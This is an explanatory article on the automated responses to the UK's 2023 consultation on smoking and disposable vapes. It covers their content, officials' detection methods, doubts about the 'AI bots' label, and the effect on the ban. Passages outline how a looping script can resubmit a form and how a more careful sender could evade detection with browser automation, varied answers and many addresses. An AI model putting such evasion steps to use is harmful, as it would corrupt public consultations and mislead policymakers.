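# The automated responses to the UK's 2023 consultation on smoking and disposable vapes

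## What was the consultation, and what did it ask about disposable vapes?

In the autumn of 2023 the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) asked the public for views on proposals about smoking and vaping. It received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 of them, or 76%, because it concluded that bots had sent them. A bot is a program that automates an online task, such as filling in a form, and it need not use AI. In October 2026 the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the discarded responses in the journal *Tobacco Control*. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) reports that almost all the discarded responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

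### What a consultation is

A consultation is a government's formal request for views and evidence on something it proposes to do. The UK government runs about 500 a year, according to Government Technology's *“Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation*. Departments tend to hold one once they have a draft proposal. A call for evidence is more open and can come before any proposal exists, as the University of Bath's *Responding to government consultations* explains. DHSC had issued a call for evidence on youth vaping in April 2023.

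The UK government's *Consultation Principles 2018* (2018) says departments should consult while a policy is still at a formative stage, avoid asking about issues on which they already have a final view, take the responses into account and state how many they received. This guidance has no legal force, but the courts impose firmer duties through the Gunning principles, four tests of fairness that date from 1985. Delib's *What are the 4 Gunning Principles for Public Consultations?* lists them: the proposals must still be open to change, the public must have enough information and enough time, and the decision-maker must give the responses "conscientious consideration". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a department must meet these tests even when it consults by choice.

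*Part 6 Consultation*, a guide to civil service practice, says that "a true consultation is not a referendum". It tests whether a possible decision is sensible and workable, and a minister may side with the minority if the minority has the better evidence. Headcounts are a poor guide anyway, because respondents select themselves. The polling company Ipsos warned in *Public consultations are vital* that consultations over-represent individuals and campaign groups with strong views, and complained that campaigners claim victory on the numbers regardless. Departments arguably encourage them by publishing the percentages for and against each proposal, which are the part of a consultation that an automated campaign can most easily shift.

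### How the form worked

DHSC ran the 2023 consultation on behalf of the UK's four governments. It opened on 12 October, eight days after the department published its plans in the policy paper *Stopping the start*, and closed at 11:59pm on 6 December. UK residents of any age could take part, the magazine Filter reported in *Is UK Government's "Smoke-Free Generation" Bid Losing Its Way?*. In the consultation document, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping*, ministers also asked to hear from particular groups, including teachers, doctors, local councils, shopkeepers and "the independent vaping industry".

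The consultation had 27 questions in three parts. Four were about tobacco, chiefly whether shops should ever be allowed to sell it to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. Twenty covered the flavours, packaging, price and shop display of vapes and other nicotine products, and whether to restrict disposable vapes. The last three, about on-the-spot fines for shops that sell to under-age customers, were open only to respondents in England and Wales because Scotland and Northern Ireland already had such fines.

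Most of the 27 questions were closed, with fixed options such as "agree", "disagree" and "don't know". Each of the 27 also had a free-text box where respondents could explain their answer in up to 300 words, allowing 8,100 words in total. Respondents could leave the boxes blank and skip closed questions.

In the UK government's published response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), DHSC explained that it analysed closed and free-text answers differently. It reported percentages for closed questions. For individuals' free-text answers, it used topic modelling, software that groups comments by the words they share, and at least two officials then reviewed each group and gave it a theme. Officials sorted organisations' comments by hand. In the percentages, a closed answer with no written comment therefore counted the same as one accompanied by 300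 words of evidence.

The form asked for the respondent's age, place of residence, sex, ethnic group and email address, but people could decline to give these details. A company called SocialOptic hosted the survey on its own servers. DHSC also collected each respondent's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, and said it gathered such data partly to make it harder for one person to respond several times. The change log on the consultation's web page, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping*, shows that DHSC added IP addresses to its privacy notice only after the page had gone live.

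Respondents had more room to influence the outcome on disposable vapes than on the new age of sale for tobacco, the policy that gave the consultation its name. The Cabinet Office's *Consultation principles* (2012, last revised in 2018) commits the government to consult only on issues that are "genuinely undecided". That is hard to reconcile with the consultation document, in which the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments announced that they would legislate for the new age of sale. The King's Speech on 7 November, which set out the government's programme for Parliament, then promised a bill a month before the consultation closed. The same governments wrote only that they were "considering restrictions" on disposable vapes.

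### The questions on disposable vapes

A disposable vape, also called a single-use vape, is an e-cigarette that can be neither recharged nor refilled. The consultation used a wider definition that also included vapes that could be recharged but not refilled, or refilled but not recharged.

Five of the 27 questions dealt with disposable vapes. Of the two most relevant here, the first asked whether respondents agreed "that there should be restrictions on the sale and supply of disposable vapes", and the second asked whether "restrictions on disposable vapes should take the form of prohibiting their sale and supply". Respondents could answer each with "agree", "disagree" or "don't know". The other three questions asked which further products the rules should cover, whether businesses should have at least six months to adapt, and what else would be needed for the policy to help the environment.

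The first main question was about restrictions in general, and the second was about a ban. "Restrictions" could mean a ban, but it could also mean limiting sales to licensed specialist shops, as some respondents proposed. Someone who wanted that could consistently agree with the first question and disagree with the second. Among the responses that DHSC accepted, support was lower for a ban (69%) than for restrictions in general (79.6%).

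### Why disposables were at issue

Disposable vapes had spread quickly. In surveys by Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), a British anti-smoking charity, 2.3% of adult vapers mainly used disposables in 2021 and 31% did in 2023. Among vapers aged 11 to 17, the figure for 2023 was 69%. In a separate survey in Northern Ireland, 85.7% of vapers aged 11 to 16 used disposables. Price was one likely reason. The UK government put the average disposable at £6, against £12 for a reusable device with pre-filled pods and £40 for a kit with refillable cartridges. A child could buy a disposable with pocket money and didn't have to charge it at home or refill it.

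The environmental complaint was at least as prominent. A disposable vape contains plastic, copper, rubber and a lithium battery, and people throw the whole thing away when the charge or the liquid runs out. Research by the pollster YouGov for the recycling organisation Material Focus found that people in the UK dropped almost five million a week as litter or put them in general waste. Lithium batteries can catch fire when a refuse lorry crushes them. Producers already had legal duties to deal with electrical waste, but the government judged that few of the businesses newly selling disposables complied. The questions about disposables were in the youth vaping part of the form, but ministers presented the possible restriction mainly as an environmental measure. Lynne Neagle, then a deputy health minister in Wales, summarised the proposal as restricting supply "due to environmental concerns".

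The argument for keeping disposables starts with the harm from smoking, which causes about 80,000 deaths a year in the UK. The government accepted throughout that vapes help adults to quit, and estimated that an average smoker in England would save around £670 a year by switching. If nearly a third of adult vapers mainly used disposables, a ban would affect many people who had given up cigarettes or were trying to, and some of them might return to smoking. Respondents who opposed restrictions made this point and called instead for better enforcement of the existing rules. Clive Bates (2026), in *Think carefully before you sign this letter*, lists the loss of "cheap, convenient disposables" among several anti-vaping measures and asks how any of them will help to reduce smoking.

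The dispute is awkward because both sides point to the same features. Disposable vapes are cheap and need no separate equipment, which suits a 14-year-old but also a smoker who wants to try vaping once without spending £40. The UK government acknowledged this when it called the case for action "finely balanced". It chose a ban because of waste, price and convenience, and reasoned that adults would still have reusable vapes. It could only predict whether smokers would switch to reusables. Evidence from people who had used disposables to quit would have helped, but a ticked box alone could not provide it.

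### The tobacco industry question

In one compulsory question, DHSC asked all respondents to disclose any direct or indirect links to the tobacco industry, including funding. It did so because the UK is a party to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, and Article 5.3 of that treaty obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's vested interests. Such declarations have become usual in UK consultations on tobacco, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Responses to Public Consultations in the UK*.

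307 respondents declared a link. DHSC summarised their views under each question but did not take them into account when it settled the policy. Of these respondents, 65% of those who answered the question on flavours opposed restrictions, while 64% of those who answered the question on disposables supported them. A health minister later confirmed the figure of 307 in a written answer carried by the website Parallel Parliament, and said there were no plans to publish the names of all the organisations that had responded.

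Article 5.3 did not stop tobacco companies from taking part. The University of Bath's *Big tobacco resorts to old tricks* describes a study of 43 documents that tobacco and nicotine companies and related organisations submitted openly, some to this consultation and some to the parliamentary committee that examined the resulting bill. But the safeguard works only when respondents disclose their interests, so a company that answered through an undeclared intermediary would have passed as a member of the public.

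DHSC also did not directly ask respondents whether they had ties to the vaping industry, though vape retailers and others in the trade did respond. The omission is understandable, because the treaty concerns tobacco and ministers had expressly invited independent vaping businesses to respond. But an importer of disposable vapes with no tobacco connections did not have to declare an interest, despite having an obvious stake in the two questions on disposables. Readers cannot tell from the published figures how many responses came from people in that position.

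### Who gave the accepted responses

After DHSC removed the automated responses, 27,921 remained, from 896 organisations and 27,025 individuals. The organisations included the British Medical Association (BMA), which welcomed the smoking proposals. Some individuals responded in a professional capacity, and 148 of the professionals and organisations attached further evidence.

DHSC had already given a similar total on the day the consultation closed. It said that around 25,000 people had responded, as Drink and Drugs News reported in *Majority of public behind ‘smokefree generation’ plans, says government*. Either officials had already excluded the automated responses, or most of them had not yet arrived.

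The individuals were not a cross-section of the country. The UK government compared their ages with official population estimates for 2021:

| Age | Share of individual respondents | Share of UK population |
|---|---|---|
| 13 to 14 | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| 15 to 17 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| 18 to 24 | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| 25 to 34 | 18.6% | 13.5% |
| 35 to 44 | 23.4% | 13.0% |
| 45 to 54 | 24.3% | 13.2% |
| 55 to 64 | 15.1% | 12.7% |
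| 65 to 74 | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| 75 or above | 2.4% | 8.7% |

People aged 35 to 54 supplied nearly half of the responses but make up about a quarter of the population. The population figure includes children under 13, while the respondent figure does not. Among people aged 13 and over, the group's share is roughly 31%, still well below its share of responses. Only 248 respondents gave an age under 18, although the consultation was largely about what teenagers buy.

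The geographic imbalance was smaller. England had 80.3% of individual respondents and 84.3% of the population, while Scotland (11.4% against 8.2%) and Northern Ireland (4.5% against 2.8%) were over-represented. Within England, the South West was over-represented, with 16% of respondents and 10.1% of residents, while London and the East of England were under-represented. These differences could affect a result because opinion varied by region. For example, 79% of individuals in Northern Ireland supported the new age of sale for tobacco, compared with 51.4% in Wales.

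## What did the automated responses contain, and did AI produce them?

None of the 90,835 responses that DHSC discarded included a written comment, and almost all answered just three questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. No published evidence shows that AI played any part in them, although many news reports in October 2026 attributed them to "AI bots". An ordinary script of a few lines could have sent them all.

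### Who discovered the bots

Some coverage implied that academics had uncovered the bots in 2026. In *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, the Swansea councillor Peter Black (2026) quotes a Mirror report that "experts made the discovery" when they analysed 118,756 responses. The summary of International Business Times UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* (2026) also credits researchers with finding that bots had generated 90,835 of the responses.

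DHSC discovered the automated responses and published their number itself almost three years earlier, in the government's response to the consultation. That response came out on 29 January 2024, according to the minister's written answer on Parallel Parliament. DHSC wrote in it that it had "unambiguously identified" 90,835 responses as the work of "automated programmes, commonly known as bots".

The UK government drew little attention to the automated responses. In the executive summary, it wrote that it had received "nearly 28,000 responses", the number left after officials had removed the bots. The full total of 118,756 appeared further down, in a passage on who had responded. A short paragraph on method explained how officials had recognised the bots, but did not cover which questions the bots had answered or which side their answers supported. The minister's written answer also gave only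 the figure of nearly 28,000. A reader who stopped at the summary would not have learned about the bots, which may be why the story still seemed new in 2026.

According to *A public consultation on the revision of the tobacco taxation directive* (2025), by the French campaign group National Committee Against Smoking, the Mirror reported in 2024 that three quarters of the roughly 120,000 contributions were automated. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a paper on the industry's arguments that Gilmore and her colleagues published in March 2025, mentions in passing that "around 90,000 were suspected bots". In October 2026 Gilmore and Maani added an account of the answers.

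### How the study worked

Maani, of the University of Edinburgh, and Gilmore, of the University of Bath, based their short report on reports that DHSC had already published and on a request under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to ask for records that public bodies hold. DHSC turned down their broader requests. It eventually released a summary table and a CSV file, a plain table that spreadsheet programs can open, with the answers given in the flagged responses but no metadata or demographic details. The fullest account of their report is Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), an article on a website that covers AI.

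The researchers had the answers from only the flagged responses, not all 118,756, as the Mirror reported. For the rest, they relied on the percentages in the government's response. They ran no bot detection of their own and accepted DHSC's division into fraudulent and genuine responses, because they could not check it from the release.

Within those limits the evidence is good. The file came from the department that ran the survey, and counting ticked boxes leaves little room for interpretation. The evidence can establish what the flagged responses contained, but much less about how someone produced them, because the details that might help, such as times, connections and browser information, are metadata. UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body, paid for the study, and both researchers declared no competing interests.

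### What the responses contained

Every flagged response contained only multiple-choice selections, with all 27 free-text boxes left empty. According to Bot Mutiny, 90,833 of the responses answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those disagreed with restrictions on disposable vapes. Maani and Gilmore also found that "the same number" gave social media as how they had learnt of the consultation.

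Only two responses did not fit the three-question pattern, and at most 90 of the others did not oppose the restrictions. These exceptions could be trial runs, faults in the program or real people whom DHSC had flagged by mistake. The rest of the roughly 90,000 responses expressed the same opinion about one proposal and gave no reason for it. They did not address the new age of sale for tobacco, which was the main subject of the consultation, or flavours, packaging and price.

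The answer about social media shows only which option the operator selected, because a program sent the same answer 90,000 times. The operator may have thought it the most believable option, or may have filled in the form once, truthfully, and then copied the result. In a genuine response, the answer would show how news of the consultation had spread, but here it is not evidence that anyone organised the campaign on social media.

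### Which three questions?

Two of the three questions are clear from the findings. One was whether there should be restrictions on the sale and supply of disposable vapes, and another was how the respondent had heard about the consultation. The latter is not among the 27 policy questions in the UK government's consultation document, so it must have been one of the background questions that were also on the online form. Those background questions probably explain why *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* and a related paper, *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*, both count 71 questions.

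The remaining question was most likely the compulsory one about links to the tobacco industry, since even a minimal response had to answer it. That would also reconcile the three questions with the University of Bath's announcement that almost all the automated responses "focused on a single consultation question", because only one of the three would have been about policy.

Another candidate is the follow-up question, which asked whether restrictions should take the form of a ban. Someone who wanted to keep disposables on sale had good reason to answer it. But if the bots answered it as well as the other two, they left out the compulsory question, which would be possible only if the program had bypassed the form's checks. They would also have targeted two policy questions, contrary to the university's description.

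If the bots skipped the question on a ban, they could not have altered its percentages, even if they affected the result on restrictions in general. If they answered the question on tobacco links, each response included a declaration on the operator's behalf, presumably that there were none. The file that DHSC released to Maani and Gilmore should show which questions the bots answered.

### Where the "AI" label came from

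DHSC did not mention AI in its account of the fraudulent responses. The University of Bath kept to the words "bot" and "automated" in its announcement. It compared the case with earlier research on social bots, programs that run social media accounts and have spread health misinformation, including posts promoting e-cigarettes. Bot Mutiny points out that Maani and Gilmore did not state what technology had generated the responses. Maani and Gilmore described the episode as apparently the first documented case of "large-scale automated interference" in a formal consultation on public health policy.

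In its coverage of the study on 27 October 2026, the Guardian described the episode as apparently the UK's first organised "attempt to use AI to derail health policymaking". Bot Mutiny traces the "AI bots" label to that article. But BMJ Group, which publishes *Tobacco Control*, also used the phrase in its press release, so the newspaper may have taken it from there. A shared source would explain why so many outlets used the same words within a day or so.

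One of them was Doctors.net.uk, a website for the medical profession. Its article, *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026), put the claim in quotation marks in the headline, but its first sentence said without quotation marks that artificial intelligence bots had created the responses. The Mirror wrote "AI robots". In Spain, Redacción Médica's *Una campaña de bots intenta frenar la prohibición de los vapeadores* (2026) attributed the claim to the researchers, saying they believed this could be the first use of AI to interfere with important health policies. Their actual claim was about automation, and they had avoided the term "AI".

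*AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies* (Sarwar, 2026), an article on the technology site Digital Trends, also presents the event as current, although the bots sent their responses in autumn 2023. Readers who see "AI bots" and "now" in a headline from late 2026 will naturally think of the AI systems of that time, which can operate a web browser and write tens of thousands of different comments. The flagged responses show no sign of such abilities.

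### Why a simple script would have been enough

When someone submits an online form, their browser sends the website a short message that lists the questions and the chosen answers in coded form. A program can send an identical message without displaying the form. Its operator fills in the form once, copies the message the browser sent, and writes a loop that sends it repeatedly. Some surveys give each visitor a new session number, so the program needs a few more lines of code to request one before each submission. Programmers have used this technique for about as long as web forms have existed.

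Sending that many responses would also take little time. A program that sent one per second would need just over 25 hours to send 90,835, and the consultation was open for eight weeks.

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce any number of comments that make the same argument in different words, so that they look like the work of different people. Many such comments in the free-text boxes could have created themes for officials to report, but the sender left the boxes empty. Anyone who already had a language model connected to the program could have filled at least one box with little effort, so the empty boxes are some evidence that the program wasn't connected to one.

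The lack of comments is not conclusive evidence against the use of AI. A sender who cared only about the published percentages did not need to write comments, because a ticked box counted the same without one. Comments would also have given officials more text in which to find repeated phrases. But this explanation does not support the "AI" label either, because such a sender had no use for a language model's main strength, which is writing text.

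DHSC's description of the fraud supports the same conclusion. Officials found responses that were "often duplicated many times", arrived at high frequency and did not fit the order of pages that a person would follow. The mismatch in page order suggests a program that sent its answers directly to the server, because an AI agent operating a web browser would have followed that order. Such agents were also at an early stage in 2023.

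### The best case for the label

If AI was used, it was most plausibly to write the program. ChatGPT had been available for almost a year when the consultation opened, and it could already write short scripts like this. Someone with little programming experience could have described the form, asked for code that would submit it repeatedly, and pasted any error messages back into the chat until the code worked. Many people were using chatbots this way by then, and the sender may have been one of them.

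If that happened, the flagged responses would look exactly as they do, because a web server receives the same message whether a person or a chatbot wrote the code that sent it. The lack of any trace of AI in the answers therefore neither rules out nor supports the idea that AI helped with the script. The Guardian's phrase about an attempt "to use AI" suggests much more than help with a few lines of code.

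Most readers will take "AI" to mean something like ChatGPT, though many people now use it for any software that does something a person would otherwise do. The newspapers made no mistake by that looser definition, but it makes every bot an AI bot, so the word adds nothing to "bot". Whether the responses came from a language model also affects what a department should do. Officials who think one wrote them might look for ways to recognise machine-written text, which would have been useless against 90,835 responses that contained no text.

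It is also possible that the Guardian's reporters knew something that Maani and Gilmore did not publish, but nothing in the remarks that Bot Mutiny quotes from the article suggests this. Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos told the newspaper that AI "makes fake responses far harder to spot", which is a general point and an odd description of responses that DHSC had spotted within weeks. Maani warned that future campaigns could become harder to catch, and told Bowthorpe that the tools for distorting debates about health would probably become more powerful "as technology advances". Both were worried about what AI could do to the next consultation, and that worry may have influenced the description of this one.

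### What would count as evidence of AI

Written comments would have been the most useful evidence. Thousands of comments that make the same points in the same order, but in different words, are a reason to suspect a language model, and careless operators sometimes leave in a sentence that the chatbot addressed to them. Even written comments can be inconclusive, however. When the anti-lobbying firm Impact Unfiltered examined 18,480 contributions to a European Commission consultation on tobacco tax in 2025, it concluded that actors linked to the tobacco industry had automatically generated about half of them. The National Committee Against Smoking reported that nearly 8,000 made the same argument about illicit trade. Repetition on that scale suggests coordination, but people can repeat an argument a campaign gave them, and a program can copy it without AI.

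Claims about AI in such cases are also open to dispute. The Dutch outlets Pointer and NOS alleged that Philip Morris had used AI to rig an EU tobacco consultation, and that the responses concerned made up 30% of the total. *Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports that the company denied rigging the consultation and said it was "committed to facilitating participation". Nobody has yet put forward evidence that AI was used in the UK case.

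Without comments, an investigator would need the survey's technical records. These might show whether each visitor loaded the pages, how long they spent on them and what browser they appeared to use, which could distinguish a simple looping script from an AI agent that was reading the form. Some of these records may no longer exist, because the UK government promised in its privacy notice to keep personal data, including IP addresses, for no more than a year after the consultation closed, and to ask the survey's hosting company to delete its copy after a year.

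Even complete records would not show who or what wrote the program. Someone would have to identify the sender first, and then find the code, get the sender's account of how they made it, or match the campaign to a conversation stored by a chatbot company.

### Other errors in the coverage

The reports also disagree on the share of responses that DHSC classified as fraudulent. Bowthorpe wrote 77%, while DHSC's figures, the university and most of the press give 76%. The exact share is 76.49%, which rounds to 76%. Rounding it to 76.5% and then rounding again would give 77%.

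The claim that 77% of the accepted responses supported restrictions on disposables has also circulated. DHSC's figure was 79.6%, which the Mirror repeated and the University of Bath expressed as four out of five. Support for an outright ban was 69%, so 77% doesn't match that either. It may be the mistaken percentage for the bots, misapplied to the accepted responses.

A more substantial mistake concerns the law. The Mirror described the consultation as one for the Tobacco and Vapes Act, and according to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Guardian reported that the Act included the ban on disposable vapes. But the UK government announced in January 2024 that it would legislate for the ban "separately" from its main bill on smoking and vaping. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* lists disposables among the subjects covered by the consultation but not the bill, and the Scottish government drafted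 its version of the ban as environmental regulations. The bots therefore concentrated on a proposal that was never part of the bill the newspapers linked them to.

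## How did officials identify the responses, and could they have been wrong?

DHSC identified the automated responses mainly by how they arrived. They did not follow the path a person takes through the form, many were identical, and they came in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses. Officials were almost certainly right that a program had sent nearly all of the 90,835 responses. But DHSC has not released the records others would need to confirm this, and its checks were better suited to catching crude bots than careful ones.

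### Answers that did not fit the form

The UK government said it identified fraudulent responses "where the data submitted was incompatible with the survey flow". The survey flow is the order of pages and questions that a person filling in the form by hand must follow.

The form should have stopped anyone from finishing without answering the compulsory question about tobacco links, and it should have kept people in Scotland from reaching the questions about fines for shops in England and Wales. If a response lacked a compulsory answer, contained an answer to a hidden question or skipped pages that everyone had to pass through, it probably did not come from someone filling in the form in a browser. DHSC has not said which of these irregularities it found. Bot Mutiny reports Maani and Gilmore's observation that the department had not disclosed its specific detection methods.

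A faulty form could produce similar mismatches. A page might fail to load, or the software might mishandle a form that a respondent had open in two tabs. DHSC also seems to have stored unfinished responses, because the government offered in its privacy notice to remind people who had not submitted a final version. Someone who stopped halfway and returned a week later could have left an odd record.

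### Identical answers

Duplicate responses are strong evidence of automation when they contain written answers. In *Attack of the bots*, a study of an online survey of men who have sex with men, 24 supposed participants gave the same written answer to a question about how using apps made them feel. People rarely do that by chance. But the flagged consultation responses contained no writing, and almost all consisted of three ticked answers. Any two people who ticked the same three boxes and skipped the rest would have sent identical responses.

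Matching ticks are stronger evidence of duplication when the responses are long. Twenty questions with three options each allow about 3.5 billion combinations, although people with similar opinions will often choose the same ones. DHSC did not explain what it counted as a duplicate. If officials also compared technical details, such as the browser version or a session number, a match in those would be much stronger evidence than three identical ticks.

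Unanswered questions are not, by themselves, a sign that a response was automated. *Identifying and Analyzing Bot-Generated Responses in Online Health Care Surveys*, a 2026 study, found that "probable humans" left an average of 13% of questions unanswered, compared with 5% for "suspected bots". Officials would therefore have risked excluding real people if they had discarded responses just for being incomplete.

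### Many responses from few addresses

Many people may share one IP address. Everyone in an office, hospital or university may reach the internet through one or two addresses, and mobile phone companies often give many customers the same address. DHSC had invited doctors, teachers and council staff to respond, so it should have expected some clusters of genuine responses from the same address.

A sudden rush of responses can also be genuine, since an email from a campaign group may prompt hundreds of people to respond in one evening. The survey in *Attack of the bots* received 13 responses in about six months, then more than 500 in a single hour after the link appeared on social media. The link could have attracted people as well as bots, but illogical answers and far-flung locations also suggested that most of the new responses came from bots.

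The number of flagged responses to the vaping consultation is hard to explain innocently. Even if they had been spread evenly over the eight weeks, one would have arrived every 53 seconds, day and night. DHSC accepted only about 500 responses a day from the whole country. If the "small number" of addresses was 100, each sent about 900 responses on average. But DHSC published neither the number of addresses nor the rate, so readers can't check its description.

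### Why the signs are stronger together

Each innocent explanation accounts for one sign but not the others. Students at a university share an address, but they still go through the form in order. A faulty page would affect people at thousands of different addresses. People who happen to tick the same boxes do so from different places and at different times.

If each check wrongly caught one genuine response in 100, a single check would discard about 280 out of 28,000. If officials discarded only responses that failed all three checks, and the errors were unrelated, they would wrongly discard one in a million. Errors are sometimes related; for example, an office with outdated browsers could send responses that are both clustered and broken. The risk would still be far lower than with a single check.

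DHSC said it classified the responses as automated because they did not match the survey flow. It added that they were "often" duplicated and sent at high frequency from a few addresses, but it did not say that a response had to show all three signs. Some of the 90,835 may have shown only the first.

Other researchers look for further signs of automated responses. *A Community-Based Assessment of Attitudes, Health Impacts and Protective Actions*, a study of a hangar fire in California, lists very fast completion, surveys that start or finish at exactly the same time, and similar email addresses. DHSC asked respondents for an email address, so officials may have been able to make some of these comparisons, but they did not mention making any.

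### The change to the privacy notice

DHSC published the consultation page on 12 October 2023. On 16 October, it added "IP address" to the personal information listed in the privacy notice, according to the UK government's update history. The page gives no reason for the change.

Officials may have noticed a flood of responses over the first weekend and started to record IP addresses. They may equally have realised that the notice had left out something the software was already recording, since surveys routinely collect IP addresses. The UK government's *Smart data opportunities in digital markets privacy notice*, for example, says that the survey supplier collects them to stop multiple responses. The change to the notice is therefore weak evidence that DHSC had already seen the bots.

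The update shows when DHSC disclosed that it was collecting addresses, but not when it started. If it started only on 16 October, it had no addresses for responses from the first four days and must have judged those by other signs.

Ireland's health department held its own consultation on vaping that winter. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told* (2024) reports that the department received 15,821 responses but could not identify any as fraudulent because it collected no addresses or other identifying information. It accepted "at face value" anyone's claim to live in Ireland.

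### What outsiders could not check

The best evidence would be in the technical records on the servers of SocialOptic, which hosted the survey. The Department of Health and Social Care names SurveyOptic as the software behind its consultation website. According to the website's privacy information, the supplier will look at personal data only if the department asks it to, and only to help the department or a respondent. The department has not said whether its own officials or the company identified the automated responses.

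Maani and Gilmore tried to obtain the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Bot Mutiny describes three stages:

- They asked for all the responses, and DHSC refused on grounds of cost. A central government department can do this if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work.
- They asked for only the responses that DHSC had clearly identified as automated. DHSC refused again, because it considered the metadata and demographic details exempt under sections 24 and 31 of the Act.
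- They asked for only the answers, and DHSC released them.

Section 24 lets a public body withhold information when necessary to safeguard national security. Section 31 covers information whose release would be likely to harm law enforcement, including the prevention and detection of crime. Under both sections, the public body must weigh the harm against the public interest in disclosure. Public bodies also use section 24 to protect their computer systems, so the reference to national security does not mean that DHSC suspected a foreign government.

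DHSC had a reasonable motive for secrecy. If it revealed, for example, that it investigated any address that sent more than 20 responses an hour, future senders could stay within that limit. Other consultations may also use the same software. But DHSC had already published the three signs, from which a sender could learn to follow the order of the pages, vary the answers and use more addresses. The case for secrecy is strongest for exact thresholds and technical details. It is weaker for demographic answers, because the claimed ages of fake respondents seem unlikely to help anyone evade detection, unless a pattern in them had helped officials to catch the bots.

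Other requests for information have not helped anyone to check the bots. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)* drew on responses that a journalist had obtained from DHSC, but the journalist had asked for those of just 13 named organisations to avoid a refusal on cost. In June 2024 the Information Commissioner, who rules on complaints about such refusals, considered another request about the consultation and decided that DHSC could withhold some information to protect international relations (ICO, *Department of Health and Social Care*, 2024). The Commissioner did not rule on the use of sections 24 and 31. In *Smoking*, a written answer to Parliament about who had responded, the health minister Andrea Leadsom (2024) put the total at nearly 28,000, which left out the responses that officials had removed.

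### Did officials discard genuine responses?

The released answers suggest that officials discarded very few genuine responses, at least from people who answered like the accepted respondents. If a fault in the form or a shared network had caused genuine responses to be discarded at random, the discarded responses would have resembled the accepted ones. Many would have contained comments or answers about tobacco, and about four in five would have supported restrictions on disposable vapes. But none contained a comment, and at most about 90 of those that fitted the three-question pattern did not oppose restrictions. If four in five of the people wrongly discarded supported restrictions, there could have been only about 110 such people in that group.

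This calculation does not cover people who answered like the bots. A vaper who followed a link from social media, opposed restrictions on disposables and skipped everything else would look the same as a bot in the released file. If officials had treated that pattern as a sign of fraud, they would have discarded every such person's response, and the discarded responses would be uniform because officials had selected them that way. DHSC's description of the flow test suggests that officials looked at how the data arrived, but only the technical records could confirm this.

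A program could also have sent the responses on behalf of real people. A campaign website could invite supporters to click a button and then submit the government's form for them. Its server would skip the normal pages and send thousands of identical answers from a few addresses, so these responses would show all three of DHSC's signs. The signs are good evidence that software sent the responses, but they don't rule out that real people had asked it to.

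This explanation is unlikely. A group with 90,000 supporters would have had more than three times as many supporters as there were accepted responses. It would have had every reason to publicise that support, and good reason to protest when DHSC announced in January 2024 that it had discarded the group's responses. No such protest appears to be on record. The explanation would be much more plausible if the responses had come with names or working email addresses.

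Assuming everyone whose response DHSC accepted answered the question on restrictions, about 22,200 of them supported the idea. Support would fall below half only if officials had wrongly discarded more than 16,500 genuine opponents, or 18% of the flagged responses. An error that large seems unlikely, because none of the flagged responses included written comments.

### Did automated responses remain?

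Much less is known about this kind of error. Maani and Gilmore had no accepted responses to check for bots that officials had missed. A DHSC spokesperson said in 2026 that the department's controls "worked effectively in this case", Bot Mutiny reports. That is fair for the bots the department caught, but it cannot count any it missed.

A slightly more careful sender could have avoided all three signs. A program can operate a real browser, visit every page in order, vary its answers, wait several minutes between responses and use a different address each time. None of this requires AI, although AI makes it easier to add convincing comments. The sender of the flagged responses evidently did not take these steps, but another sender, on either side of the argument, might have.

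The published result limits how many bots of the same kind could have gone undetected. About 20% of the accepted responses to the question on restrictions did not support them, so even if all of these were automated, there would be no more than about 5,700. Many clearly came from real people who explained their objections. There is no similar limit on bots that supported restrictions, because their responses would have been part of the majority, but no published evidence suggests that there were any.

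If the data could not have come through the form's normal pages, officials had good reason to be confident that a program had sent it. DHSC's claim to have "unambiguously identified" the bots can therefore be fair for the responses it removed, but it does not rule out bots among those it kept.

### What would settle the matter

DHSC could answer most of the doubts without publishing any IP addresses. It could replace each address, or range of neighbouring addresses, with a letter and state how many responses came from each. It could also state how many flagged responses arrived each hour, how many failed each check and how many failed all three. If 30,000 identical responses came from "address A" in one night, few people would still suspect that officials had mistaken people sharing a university network for a bot.

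The same figures for the accepted responses would help identify the opposite error, in which officials kept automated responses. They would show whether any address had sent an unusually large number of accepted responses, and whether officials had treated supporters and opponents of restrictions alike. They could not expose a sender who had used thousands of addresses. An independent auditor could examine the original records in confidence, including the email addresses, and test the exact rules without revealing them to future senders.

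It may be too late for a full audit, because DHSC's one-year limit on keeping personal information ran out on 6 December 2024. However, some of the metadata seems to have still existed when Maani and Gilmore asked for it, because DHSC told them it was exempt, and a department that no longer has a record would normally say so. The UK government's privacy notice also allows DHSC to keep anonymised information indefinitely, so DHSC could still publish the counts if officials made them before deleting the addresses.

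## Could the automated responses have stopped the ban?

The 90,835 automated responses probably would not have stopped the ban, although they could have turned a published majority of about four to one in favour of restricting disposable vapes into a similar majority against. Ministers had reasons for the ban that did not depend on the count, and they went ahead with restrictions on vape flavours even though more respondents opposed those than supported them.

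### The published result

The UK government reported that 79.6% of the people and organisations that answered the first main question agreed with restrictions on disposable vapes, 18% disagreed and 2.4% did not know. On whether the restrictions should take the form of a ban, 69% agreed, 26.2% disagreed and 4.9% did not know. Support varied between groups:

| Group | Agreed with restrictions | Agreed with a ban |
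|---|---|---|
| All accepted respondents | 79.6% | 69% |
| Individuals in England | 78.6% | 68.1% |
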